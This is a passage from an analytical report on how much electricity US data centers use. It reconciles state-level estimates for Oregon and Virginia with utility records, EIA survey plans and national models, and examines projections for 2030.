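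Electricity use is harder to estimate for the 44 smaller or shared facilities. They have 29% of the floor space, so they would use 4.1 of the 14.0 TWh if electricity use were proportional to floor space. They probably use less, since retail sites usually need less power per square foot. The average retail facility in Oregon has 1.6 MW of IT power and the average telco facility has 0.2 MW, while planned hyperscale sites average 47.6 MW. Most of the electricity outside the hyperscale category therefore probably goes to wholesale buildings.

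These differences could together explain more than the 2.9 TWh gap, which suggests that the conversion methods partly offset them. If the 44 other facilities used 2 TWh in 2025, the 67 hyperscale ones used 12.0 TWh, less than the 12.6 TWh that Guidi and colleagues' rate per square foot gives for the same space in an earlier period. Wirkkala and Ferreira may well have assumed that a given building draws less power than Guidi and colleagues did. The size of that effect can't be determined without their values for utilization and load factor, and Guidi and colleagues' own range for Oregon, from 9.1 to 13.3 TWh, is wider than the whole gap.

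Together, the two studies make it likely that data centers of all types used at least a fifth of the electricity sold in Oregon in 2025. Their agreement is limited as evidence because both teams started from a data company's figures for each site's power. If such companies tend to record planned instead of installed equipment, both estimates would be too high.

An older figure of about 11%, now of historical interest only, still circulates. It comes from Sightline Institute's *A Climate Hawks Guide to Northwest Data Centers*, which came out in May 2025. The latest annual sales data from the EIA were then for 2023, so the figure most likely describes that year. Most of the difference between 11% and 23% must come from how people made the estimates, not from two years of growth. In 2023, 11% of Oregon's 58.0 TWh of sales was 6.4 TWh, and a rise from there to 14.0 TWh would be 7.6 TWh. Total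 sales rose by only about 3 TWh over the same two years, so for both figures to be right, other customers would have had to cut their use by more than 4 TWh, about a tenth.

### The projection for 2030

Wirkkala and Ferreira project that data centers in Oregon will use 24.8 TWh by 2030, 77% more than in 2025. Their chart shows data centers' share rising to about 41% by then. According to a note on the slide, the shares from 2026 onward are calculated against the state's total demand in 2025, so they don't account for later changes in that total.

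The 41% figure is a poor forecast of data centers' share in 2030 because it divides their projected 2030 use (24.8 TWh) by 2025 sales (60.9 TWh), which don't include the electricity new data centers would add. Other customers used about 46.9 TWh in 2025 (60.9 minus data centers' 14.0). If their use stays flat, total sales in 2030 will be 71.7 TWh (46.9 plus 24.8), and data centers' share will be about 35%.

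| Assumption about total demand in 2030 | Total (TWh) | Share for 24.8 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2025 | 60.9 | 41% |
| Other customers flat, new data center load added | 71.7 | 35% |
| 25% above 2025 | 76.1 | 33% |
| 40% above 2025 | 85.3 | 29% |

The last two rows draw on state modeling that Bayer (2026), of the Oregon Department of Energy, presented to the same committee in May. In that modeling, Oregon's total load rises by more than 25% by 2030 even if load from the technology industry grows half as fast as in the main scenario. That total is 11% below the main scenario's, which implies that load grows by about 40% in the main scenario. The starting year may be earlier than 2025, so these two rows are only illustrations. Still, if the 24.8 TWh is right, they make 35% look more like the upper end of a reasonable range than the middle.

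A rough check suggests that the 24.8 TWh may be too high. The 32 planned facilities consist of 19 wholesale sites, which the slides put at about 30 MW each on average, eight hyperscale sites at 47.6 MW and five powered shells. If the shells are as large as 50 MW each, the whole pipeline comes to about 1,200 MW of IT power. At a PUE of 1.25, it would use 13.1 TWh a year at constant full power. The projected increase of 10.8 TWh is 82% of that maximum, but no load coefficient in the Harvard-led study exceeds 0.70.

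Existing buildings could account for the rest of the increase. Many that opened recently are probably still filling up, and those that opened partway through 2025 will run for full years from now on. If existing buildings add nothing and the new sites run at 58% of capacity, data centers would use about 21.6 TWh in 2030, or 32% of electricity sales if other customers' use stays flat.

Construction could also fall behind. S&P Global (2026) reported in August that some active projects in Hillsboro, the main data center market in western Oregon, had struggled to get enough electricity for their full planned size, and that securing power there takes much longer than it used to. But Wirkkala and colleagues do not try to predict development beyond the projects already identified, so any large campus announced and finished before 2030 would add to their projected total.

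## What utilities and official statistics record

Utilities meter and bill the data centers they serve, so they know the electricity use that the research teams had to estimate. A meter reading already includes cooling and reflects how full the building is, so utilities don't need a PUE or a load coefficient.

Metered sales leave out the power that data centers generate on site. They are also recorded separately by each utility, which has records only for its own customers, so in most states a statewide total requires adding up figures from several companies. Whoever compiles the total must also decide which accounts are data centers. A warehouse full of servers is easy to classify, but a bank with a server room in its headquarters may have one meter for the whole building.

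### Why no official state share exists

The EIA collects annual electricity sales from utilities on Form EIA-861. The form divides customers into four groups, which VPAP's *Commercial vs. Residential Energy Use* (2025) lists as commercial, industrial, residential and transportation. Data centers usually count as commercial, along with offices, shops and hospitals. The survey therefore gives a state's total electricity sales but not its sales to data centers, though the same utilities could report both.

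Data centers appear in official figures only as unusual growth in the commercial sector. EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) reports that Virginia's commercial sales rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, far faster than in any other state except Texas. The agency attributes most of the increase to data centers but also names electric vehicles and building electrification, and the sales totals don't separate the three. The increase is also a net figure. If offices and shops had cut their use by 2 TWh over those years, for example, other commercial customers would have added about 32 TWh.

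### Dominion's 28%

The best metered evidence for Virginia is in Dominion Energy's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026), which the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in February. The report states that data centers made up 28% of electricity sales in 2025 and 26% in 2024 at its subsidiary Virginia Electric and Power Company, which has about 2.8 million customers in Virginia and North Carolina.

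The 28% does not contradict the 15.5% that Aldern gives for hyperscale data centers' share of all Virginia's electricity sales. Dominion also reports how much electricity it delivered, so its percentages can be converted into terawatt-hours and then divided by the state's total. EIA's *Virginia Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) lists that total as 138.0 TWh. (The figure of about 135 TWh calculated earlier from Aldern's percentage was about 2% too low.)

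| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity Dominion delivered in Virginia and North Carolina (TWh) | 94.5 | 100.2 |
| Data centers' share of Dominion's sales | 26% | 28% |
| Dominion's sales to data centers (TWh, calculated) | 24.6 | 28.1 |
| Virginia's electricity sales (TWh) | 138.0 | about 144 to 146 (assumed) |
| Dominion's data center sales as a share of the state's | 17.8% | 19% to 20% |

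The state total for 2025 is an assumption. The lower value adds only Dominion's sales growth to the 2024 total, and the higher value applies Dominion's growth rate to the whole state.

Most of the gap between 28% and 15.5% comes from a difference in denominators. Using 2024 figures instead of 2025 removes about two of the 12.5 percentage points, and dividing by the state's sales instead of Dominion's removes about another eight. That leaves a little over two points between Dominion's 17.8%, which covers data centers of every type, and the hyperscale estimate of 15.5%.

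The conversion has some weak points. Dominion rounds its percentages, so the 2024 share could be between 17.5% and 18.1%. Its sales include North Carolina, but this probably matters little because the company says its data centers are mainly in Loudoun County, Virginia. The calculation also assumes that "electricity sales" means energy sold. If Dominion measured sales in dollars, data centers' share of the energy would probably be higher, since very large customers tend to pay less per megawatt-hour.

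Rounding affects estimates of growth more. The rounded percentages imply that data centers bought 3.5 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, or about 61% of the 5.7 TWh by which Dominion's deliveries grew. With rounding, the increase could have been anywhere from 2.5 to 4.5 TWh, or 44% to 78% of the growth.

### What the other utilities add

Dominion's 24.6 TWh is close to a minimum for Virginia's data centers in 2024, since other companies also serve some of them. Utilities other than Dominion, including the state's electric cooperatives, sold at least 43.5 TWh in Virginia that year. Each terawatt-hour of those sales that went to data centers would add 0.7 percentage points to their statewide share. If data centers bought a tenth of the 43.5 TWh, their share would be 21% instead of 17.8%.

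According to the EIA, Virginia's commercial sales rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025. Dominion sold data centers 28.1 TWh in 2025, and some of those sites were already running in 2019, so at least about 2 TWh of the growth, and probably several times that, came from elsewhere. Data centers that buy from cooperatives are a likely source, as are the electric vehicles and buildings that the EIA mentions.

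Some large customers in Virginia can buy their energy from a competing supplier and pay the local utility only to deliver it. The EIA's profile records 6.0 TWh of such sales in 2024. If data centers bought some of that energy and Dominion left it out of its percentage, their true share is even higher.

### Does Dominion's total show an undercount?

Dominion's figures also provide a limited check on the inventory by Guidi and colleagues, who estimated 21.0 TWh for 142 hyperscale sites in Virginia. Their period runs four months later than the calendar year. If Dominion's sales to data centers grew at the pace above, they would have been about 25.7 TWh over that period.

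The 4.7 TWh difference between the two figures is little electricity for all of Dominion's other data centers. Virginia had 451 data centers in 2024, according to a chart in a Virginia Business report on testimony by Stan Blackwell, who directs Dominion's data center practice. If all 142 sites were among them and were Dominion customers, the other 309 would average about 15 gigawatt-hours a year, a tenth of the study's estimate for a typical Virginia site. Some are surely that small, but the average is low for the world's largest data center market.

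There are several possible explanations. One hyperscale site can consist of several buildings, so the 142 may cover far more than 142 of the 451. Some of the 142 probably buy their power from cooperatives, which would leave more of Dominion's total for everyone else. Or the inventory's estimate for its Virginia sites could be somewhat high. Dominion's total isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

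Dominion's sales to data centers limit how large an undercount is plausible in Virginia. Nationally, the missing sites would raise the hyperscale total by almost half if the International Energy Agency's figures are right. Raising Virginia's total by the same proportion would give about 31 TWh. Even if every data center that Dominion serves were hyperscale, other utilities would have had to supply at least 5 TWh of that, more than a tenth of everything they sold in the state. This is possible, but it assumes much more than that the inventory missed some buildings, and the comparison of 28% with 15.5% alone doesn't support it.

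The same test would work in the other states. Hyperscale data centers would have reached 10% of 2024 electricity sales if utilities had sold them about 5.3 TWh in Iowa and about 3.5 TWh in Nebraska. A figure for all data centers would have to be higher to confirm the finding, because it would include smaller sites.

### Megawatts on a utility's books

Utilities also publish data center demand in megawatts, and these figures need to be read as carefully as a developer's announcement. In *Data Center Forecasting*, Blackwell (2025) expected Dominion's data center customers to reach 4.2 gigawatts (4,200 MW) of "billing demand" in 2025. Billing demand is the demand on which the utility bases part of a customer's charges, usually the customer's highest draw in a period. Blackwell put the industry's load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, at about 90%.

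Multiplying 4.2 gigawatts by 8,760 hours and by 0.90 gives 33 TWh, a third of what Dominion delivered in 2025. The annual report implies only 28.1 TWh, an average draw of 3.2 gigawatts. The forecast may have been too high, or it may describe the end of a year in which demand was climbing. Contracts can also set a minimum billing demand above what a customer draws. The 28% figure is better because Dominion reported it after the year ended.

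Dominion's load factor of 90% is consistent with the load coefficient of 0.58 that Guidi and colleagues used, because the load factor divides average draw by peak draw, while the load coefficient divides it by facility capacity. A data center with 100 MW of facility capacity might never draw more than 64 MW, because its electrical equipment has a safety margin and some of its halls are empty. If its average draw is 58 MW, its load factor is about 90% and its load coefficient is 0.58. Dominion's load factor is therefore evidence that data centers run steadily, but not that they run near the limit of their equipment.

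### Oregon's sales by type of utility

Oregon's records contain a different kind of indirect evidence. Bayer's *Data Centers and the Oregon Energy Strategy* (2026), a January presentation to a state House committee, used the state utility commission's statistics to compare electricity sales in 2014 and 2024. Residential sales rose by 6%, while commercial and industrial sales rose by 39%. Bayer also broke down the commercial and industrial sales by type of utility.

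| Who owns the utility | Change in commercial and industrial sales, 2014 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Its customers (cooperatives) | +337% |
| A local public district (public utility districts) | +33% |
| Shareholders (investor-owned utilities) | +11% |
| A city (municipal utilities) | −6% |
| All utilities | +39% |

The cooperatives' sales to commercial and industrial customers grew by 337%, to 4.37 times their 2014 level. This figure does not describe growth in the cooperatives' total sales.

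A very high percentage increase can come from a very small starting point, so the cooperatives' share of the state's total growth matters too. The other three types together probably grew by 10% to 15%, because investor-owned utilities are by far the largest of them. If so, the statewide figure of 39% implies that cooperatives' share of commercial and industrial sales rose from about 7% to 9% in 2014 to 23% to 28% in 2024, and that they account for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all the growth.

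Ordinary economic growth could hardly have quadrupled rural cooperatives' business sales while city utilities sold less. Some very large customers must have arrived. The Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *Data Centers and Energy Issues* (2026) reports that, at a meeting in May, Bayer attributed much of the growth since about 2015 to data centers, especially in the territories of cooperatives and investor-owned utilities.

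The table still can't show data centers' share of electricity sales, because its totals may also include food processors and irrigation pumps. The 11% for investor-owned utilities could combine fast growth at data centers with closures elsewhere. But the table is based on sales that utilities reported, not on a data company's list of buildings, so it makes the large increase that ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia estimated more believable.

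Oregon's energy department has no complete list either. Bayer told the advisory committee that the state lacks clear data on installed data center capacity and pieces information together from several agencies. The state's energy strategy recommends making every new large electricity user register and report, which would require action by Oregon's Environmental Quality Commission.

### From voluntary pilots to a national survey

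Federal law already gives the EIA broad powers to collect this information. In a letter on 25 March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, cited a 1974 act that covers facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". They urged the agency to make data centers and other large users report every year (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

Besides annual totals, the senators wanted data on hourly and peak use, the prices and deposits that data centers pay, and how utilities divide the cost of grid upgrades among customers. They also wanted separate figures for the electricity used by AI servers and by ordinary cloud computing, which can't currently be separated in any state's share. They asked the EIA whether its surveys would count power generated on site.

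The EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot studies on the same date as the letter. It had identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. It planned to ask each company about at least one site, using web surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in the Northern Virginia and DC area.

These pilots could not have measured data centers' share of a state's electricity sales, because a company with twenty sites could comply by reporting on one, and the agency asked different companies different subsets of questions to save them time. In a reply to Warren on 9 April, the EIA (2026) described the pilots as a way to learn which questions work and said the results would not be official statistics. The agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, promised a second round in at least three more states and said both rounds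 would be complete by the end of September. He said the EIA then planned to develop a mandatory survey.

Warren's office announced this as a victory in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). The title was premature because Abbey had only described a plan and the EIA had not yet imposed any requirement.

The EIA formally proposed a new annual survey of data centers, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover data centers whose computing equipment is designed for at least 1 MW. The EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking almost nine hours. It plans to run the survey in 2027, asking about the previous year, and the public can comment on the proposal until 26 January. The notice does not specify whether companies would have to respond. Voltgrid News also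 found no published results from the pilots.

The 1 MW threshold would cover many sites that a hyperscale inventory leaves out. Oregon's average retail data center, with 1.6 MW of computing equipment, would qualify, while its average telecommunications site, with 0.2 MW, would not. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the legal news service JD Supra.

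The survey may be less useful for state shares, though. In its notice, the EIA promises national statistics, and a survey large enough to give a good national total may still be too small to give a good total for each state. If companies can decline to answer, the EIA will also have to estimate their electricity use, which would bring back some of the uncertainty that the survey should remove.

### The new law

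Congress has ordered a separate change that looks more useful for calculating state shares. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which mainly aims to speed up permits for energy projects, requires the EIA to revise Form 861 to cover computing sites, 商傳媒 reports. Utilities would then report data center sales on the same form as their total sales, so a state's share could for the first time come from a single source, with both numbers covering the same year and utilities.

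AP's *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill aimed at lowering electricity costs* (2026) reported the Senate's approval of the bill on 19 November. The bill cleared Congress on 1 December (Gearino and Lavelle, 2026, *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions*), and President Trump signed it two days later (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). Aldern's article, which describes the bill as still before the Senate, is out of date.

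The accuracy of the resulting shares will depend on how the EIA writes the form. Utilities will need a common definition of a computing site, or one may count a bank's headquarters and another may not. Sales will still exclude power generated on site, so they will understate the electricity use of a data center that runs partly on its own gas turbines. The EIA's survey of data centers could help fill this gap, because its pilots already asked about on-site generation.

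Grid regulators are building a third set of records. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒. The register would help planners and might expose errors in the commercial inventories, but it would miss many hyperscale sites, which average 40 MW in the Harvard-led study.

### The dispute over confidentiality

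Aldern describes data center operators as "loath to disclose" their electricity use. Companies treat it as proprietary business information, according to WIRED's *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use* (2026). They have some reason for concern, because electricity use is a good guide to how much computing a site does. A rival who saw monthly readings could tell when a new group of servers came on and roughly how large it was. Competitors and other utilities negotiating with the company would also be interested in the price it pays for power.

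Warren and Hawley reply that the public has a stake in these figures because utilities build power lines and plants based on how much electricity data center operators say they will need. Without the data, they write, policymakers, utilities and communities "are operating in the dark". They also argue that unless technology companies report how much power they use, nobody can check whether they keep their promises to pay for their own supply. WIRED notes that the EIA already runs mandatory surveys of oil and gas producers, electricity generators and their industrial customers.

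Senators Warren and Hawley recommended that the EIA release the data it collects through mandatory reporting. But under the agency's November proposal, it would publish only aggregate figures, and a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality would protect each company's answers.

Calculating data centers' share of sales requires only aggregate figures, and Dominion's annual report shows that a company can publish such a share without revealing any single customer's use. But totals protect privacy less when they cover only a few customers. If two companies ran all the data centers in a state and the EIA published a total of 3.5 TWh, the company that used 2 TWh could work out that its rival used 1.5 TWh. Even in Dominion's territory, which has 54 data center customers, seven of them accounted for 72% of demand in 2025, according to Blackwell's slides.

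Statistical agencies often withhold a figure when one or two respondents dominate it. If the EIA does so here, it will most likely withhold figures for states where a few very large sites make up most of the load. Nebraska, which has eight hyperscale facilities, may be one of them.

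## National models and forecasts to 2030

No agency measures how much electricity US data centers use, so every national total comes from a model. Published estimates range from about 2% to 6% of US electricity, mostly because they cover different sets of data centers and different years. The main estimates that cover all data centers in the same year are within about a tenth of each other.

### Why the national totals differ

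Guidi and colleagues give the lowest estimate, 82 TWh, or 1.8%, for 403 hyperscale sites. They also cite International Energy Agency figures of about 200 TWh for all US data centers in 2024. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the latest estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives 192 TWh for that year. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), published in February by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry, puts the share at 4% to 5%.

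Two estimates for 2025 are higher. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, estimates that about 2,800 operating facilities used roughly 250 TWh. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, put the total at 256 TWh, according to *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, July 2026).

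| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Electricity use (TWh) | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidi and colleagues | 403 hyperscale sites | May 2024 to April 2025 | 82 | 1.8% |
| International Energy Agency | All data centers | 2024 | about 200 | about 5% (calculated) |
| EPRI | All data centers and cryptocurrency mines | 2024 | 177 to 192 | 4% to 5% |
| Smith and colleagues | All data centers, no cryptocurrency mines | 2024 | 192 | 4.7% |
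| Muller | About 2,800 facilities | 2025 | about 250 | 5% to 6% of generation |
| International Data Center Authority | All data centers | 2025 | 256 | 6% |

The agency's figure of "about 200" TWh seems to be rounded up generously. *Powering Data* (Prasad, Hoyos and colleagues, 2026) cites the agency's projection that US data centers will use 240 TWh more by 2030, a rise of 130%. That implies current use of about 185 TWh, and Pew Research Center gives 183 TWh for 2024. The lower figure slightly weakens the case that the Harvard-led inventory is an undercount. If hyperscale sites use three-fifths of 185 TWh, their total is 111 TWh instead of 120, and the 403 sites account for 74% of it instead of 68%.

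Getting from 82 to 256 TWh takes three steps. Adding the hyperscale sites missing from the inventory brings the total to between 111 and 120 TWh. Adding smaller, shared and company-owned data centers brings it to between 185 and 200 TWh. The third step is a year's growth, which Smith and colleagues put at 22% between 2024 and 2025, enough to raise their 192 TWh to about 234 TWh. Muller's total is 7% higher than that and the think tank's is 9% higher. These totals are close, though nobody has checked them against meters.

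The percentages also have different denominators. The 192 TWh at 4.7% implies total US use of about 4,090 TWh. An earlier draft by Guidi and colleagues puts 93.66 TWh at 2.10%, which implies a total of about 4,460 TWh. Using the Berkeley laboratory's total, the 82 TWh would be 2.0% of US electricity. Muller divides by generation, which is larger than sales because power lines lose some electricity.

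Some of the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Smith and colleagues describe the International Energy Agency's method as broadly consistent with their own, so a shared mistake could affect both. EPRI's total includes cryptocurrency mines and Smith and colleagues' total does not, so the two would differ if they covered the same sites. Muller's result is more useful as a check because it is based on a list of facilities. The average facility on that list uses about 89 gigawatt-hours a year, less than half the average in the hyperscale inventory, which is expected because the list includes many smaller sites.

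OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026), which reproduces EIA text, puts servers at 7% of commercial electricity use in 2025. Commercial customers buy a little over a third of US electricity, so servers' share of the national total is about 2.5%. Including cooling, storage and networking would raise that share to roughly 4%.

### Counting servers instead of buildings

Smith and colleagues started from estimates of how many servers companies had bought, how long servers stay in use and how much power each one draws, rather than from a list of sites. Their calculation has five steps.

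1. Market research firms estimate how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship each year. For 2024, the model uses 5.9 million servers and just over seven million AI chips.
2. The researchers assign the chips to servers that hold two, four, six or eight of them. This gives more than 1.5 million new AI servers with such chips in 2024.
3. They add up the machines still running, assuming that a server with AI chips lasts five years. The total for 2024 is 30.9 million servers, of which 4.2 million have AI chips.
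4. They multiply each type of server by its average power draw over a year, then add storage and networking equipment.
5. They multiply the result by PUE to include cooling and electrical losses. The national average was 1.45 in 2024, and about 1.15 in facilities serving AI equipment.

The fourth step depends on utilization, which here means how hard a server computes on average, as a fraction of its maximum:

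average power = operating power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

The same server can use very different amounts of electricity depending on its task. A hypothetical server might have a manufacturer's stated maximum of 10 kW but draw 8 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle. If it trains an AI model at 80% utilization, it averages 6.8 kW. If it answers users' requests, which engineers call inference, its utilization might be only 20%, because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours, and it would average 3.2 kW.

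Smith and colleagues say verifiable data on utilization are still lacking. The laboratory's previous report, from 2024, assumed 40% for inference. Industry experts later told the researchers that the true figure was much lower, and in the new model it reaches 20% by 2030. The researchers set idle power at 20% of the stated maximum, based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some experts suggested that it could be as high as 50% in commercial AI data centers, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly, but a hardware architect at a chip company supported the 20% figure.

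These assumptions matter more than the number of chips in the forecast for 2030.

| Change from the main forecast | Data centers' use in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| None | 649 |
| Companies install 15% fewer AI chips in the US | 578 |
| Companies install 15% more custom AI chips | 664 |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 |
| Idle power and inference utilization are both 30% instead of 20% | 782 |
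| Every assumption at its lowest value | 521 |
| Every assumption at its highest value | 843 |

Counting shipments has a large advantage over counting projects, because a developer may announce the same data center in three places but will buy the servers only once. But shipment counts don't show where in the United States a chip is installed, and for custom AI chips even the country is uncertain. The model treats all custom chips as going to US data centers, although Google sells computing time on its own chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Custom chips made up 27% of AI chip shipments in 2024, so this assumption could make the national total somewhat too high.

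The method is therefore a good check on the national total, but researchers can't use it to determine whether Iowa's share is 11% or 15%. They still need a list of data center buildings to estimate a state's share.

### EPRI's estimates for individual states

EPRI's state figures combine data on operating capacity, construction and announced plans. They cover data centers of every size, plus cryptocurrency mines. In *Powering Intelligence*, a brief based on the white paper, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues name Virginia as the only state where data centers now use more than 20% of the electricity.

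*Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, an EPRI slide deck (Scott, 2026), includes a chart that lists 48 states, apparently in order of their data center shares in 2024. Virginia comes first, followed by Oregon, Iowa and Nebraska. These four are the three states in Grist's finding and its probable fourth. Nevada, Utah, Wyoming and Arizona come next. The chart gives no percentages, so it is better evidence for the ranking than for a particular threshold.

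According to S&P Global (2024), EPRI previously estimated that data centers' share of electricity in 2023 was about a quarter in Virginia and above 11% in each of Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon.

| State | Hyperscale inventory, 2024–25 | Other evidence, all data centers | EPRI, 2023 | EPRI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 15.5% | at least 17.8% in 2024, from Dominion's sales | about 25% | over 20% |
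| Oregon | 18.6% | about 23% in 2025 | over 11% | under 20%, ranked second |
| Iowa | 13.1% | none | over 11% | under 20%, ranked third |
| Nebraska | about 10% | none | over 11% | under 20%, ranked fourth |

EPRI's older figure of 11% is the best outside support that data centers as a whole account for more than 10% of Nebraska's electricity sales. At 2024 sales, 11% would be 3.9 TWh, a little more than the 3.5 TWh estimated for the eight hyperscale sites. The difference is a plausible amount for smaller sites, but EPRI's figure doesn't prove that the hyperscale share alone reaches 10%.

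Oregon's estimates are harder to reconcile. EPRI's estimate that data centers and cryptocurrency mines used less than 20% of the state's electricity in 2024 puts their use below 11.9 TWh. The hyperscale inventory alone accounts for 11.1 TWh, which would leave at most 0.8 TWh for all other data centers and the mines. Either EPRI's estimate is a little low or the inventory's is a little high. The older figure of just over 11% is close to the one Sightline Institute used in 2025 and may be its source.

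EPRI's documents give different figures for data centers' share of electricity in Virginia. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from February, puts the share at more than 25% now and 41% to 59% in 2030. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, reported the same 2030 range. The brief gives over 20% now and 39% to 57% in 2030. The American Public Power Association combines the two, with around 25% now and 39% to 57% in 2030. EPRI may have revised its numbers soon after release.

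Utility records are easier to reconcile with a data center share of 20% in Virginia than with 25%. Dominion sold data centers 24.6 TWh in 2024, so a statewide share of 20% would require the state's other utilities to have sold them 3 TWh, about 7% of those utilities' sales. A share of 25% would require almost 10 TWh, or 23% of their sales. That is possible if the cooperatives serve many large sites, but it needs evidence.

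EPRI has also put North Dakota above 10%, estimating its 2023 share at over 15%, second only to Virginia's. But in the 2026 chart North Dakota is twelfth, one place below Texas. For North Dakota to still be at 15%, Texas would have to be at least that high, which would require its data centers to use about 71 TWh, more than a third of EPRI's national total. EPRI must therefore have cut its estimate for North Dakota substantially, and the old figure is no longer a sound reason to add the state to the list.

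The estimated share in Texas can also depend heavily on which facilities are counted. The hyperscale inventory puts it at around 1%. According to Energy Central's *Powering Intelligence*, an article about the EPRI study, data centers in Texas use about as much electricity as those in Virginia if cryptocurrency mining is included. If Virginia's data centers account for 20% of that state's electricity sales, those in Texas would use nearly 28 TWh, or about 6% of the electricity used in Texas.

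Guidi and colleagues put hyperscale data centers' electricity use in Ohio at 9.0 TWh, about 6% of the roughly 150 TWh that the state's utilities sell each year. Blanford and colleagues list Ohio among states with little current capacity, and Scott's chart places it just below the national average of 4% to 5%. Scope can't explain the disagreement, because EPRI's broader definition should produce a higher share. At least one of the two inventories is wrong about Ohio, perhaps because one counts recently opened buildings that the other still treats as planned.

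### The forecast of 9% to 17%

EPRI projects that data centers will use between 380 and 790 TWh in 2030, or 9% to 17% of US electricity. It divides unfinished projects into three stages and assumes that a different fraction of each will be running by then.

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | most | 25% | none | 9% |
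| Medium | all | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | all | all | 30% | 17% |

In a hypothetical state with 1,000 MW of projects at each stage, if "most" means 80%, the Low scenario adds 1,050 MW, Medium adds 1,850 MW and High adds 2,300 MW, all less than the 3,000 MW that a list of announcements would show. The three scenarios would be close together in a state where nearly everything is already under construction, but far apart in one where developers have mostly just announced plans.

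In the Medium scenario, eight states exceed 20% by 2030: Virginia, Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming. Oregon is already close to 20%, and the separate state study's projection of 24.8 TWh would put it well above that. Indiana, by contrast, ranks 34th of 48 in the chart for 2024, so reaching 20% would depend almost entirely on data centers that were not yet running. Energy Central adds five states where the share should exceed 10%: Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

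For data centers to reach 39% to 57% of Virginia's electricity sales by 2030, their use would have to grow faster than their share, because new data centers also increase total sales. If data centers used 20% of the state's 138 TWh in 2024 and other customers' use stays flat at about 110 TWh, data centers would need 71 TWh to reach 39% and 146 TWh to reach 57%. Even the lower figure would require adding about 7 TWh a year from 2024 to 2030, roughly twice the 3.5 TWh or so that Dominion's sales to data centers rose in 2025, though other utilities would supply some of the increase.

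EPRI's national forecast overlaps with the Berkeley laboratory's, which has a main value of 649 TWh in 2030 and a full range of 521 to 843 TWh. The two methods would fail for different reasons. Chips can sit in storage while their owners wait for a power connection, and Smith and colleagues do not model limits on grid power. A building can get approval and never fill with chips. The overlap lends some support to both forecasts, although it spans 270 TWh, more than all US data centers used in 2025.

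The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable because they assume different totals for US electricity use. The laboratory's highest case, 843 TWh, is 15.3% of the total, while EPRI's smaller 790 TWh is 17%. Smith and colleagues use a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the grid. In that forecast, electricity use outside data centers grows by 24% between 2024 and 2030, or about 3.6% a year. According to EPRI, total US load grew by 0.8% a year from 2019 to 2024. If use outside data centers grew at that rate, 649 TWh would be almost 14% of the total instead of the published 11.8%.

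Other forecasts are lower. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency forecast about 430 TWh for 2030. Its method resembles the laboratory's, and Smith and colleagues attribute the difference of more than 200 TWh between the two forecasts to assumptions about future shipments. Muller estimates that planned expansion could raise electricity use by up to 85% in the near term. An 85% increase from 250 TWh would bring use to about 460 TWh.

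AI accounts for a large part of the expected growth in data centers' electricity use but a smaller part of current use. EPRI attributes 15% to 25% of current use to AI. In the laboratory's main forecast, AI servers account for 55% of use in 2030, not counting their share of the cooling.

### Gigawatts, requests and duplicates

Forecasts in gigawatts vary even more than those in terawatt-hours because they measure different things. For 2030, Scott gives 45 to 94 gigawatts, which is close to average demand, since 45 gigawatts for a full year is 394 TWh. Blanford and colleagues give 56 to 132 gigawatts of "nominal IT capacity", the rated capacity for computing equipment. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers will need 148 gigawatts of grid connections, because on average they use only about half the power their connections can supply. Multiplying 148 gigawatts by the 8,760 hours in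 a year would therefore give about 1,300 TWh, twice the laboratory's actual forecast.

EPRI's figures imply that data centers will use their capacity more fully. In its Low scenario, electricity use roughly doubles between 2024 and 2030, but nominal capacity grows by at most 60%, from 35–44 gigawatts to 56. The rest of the increase has to come from fuller buildings or more heavily used equipment, which is plausible because many US data centers are new and half-empty.

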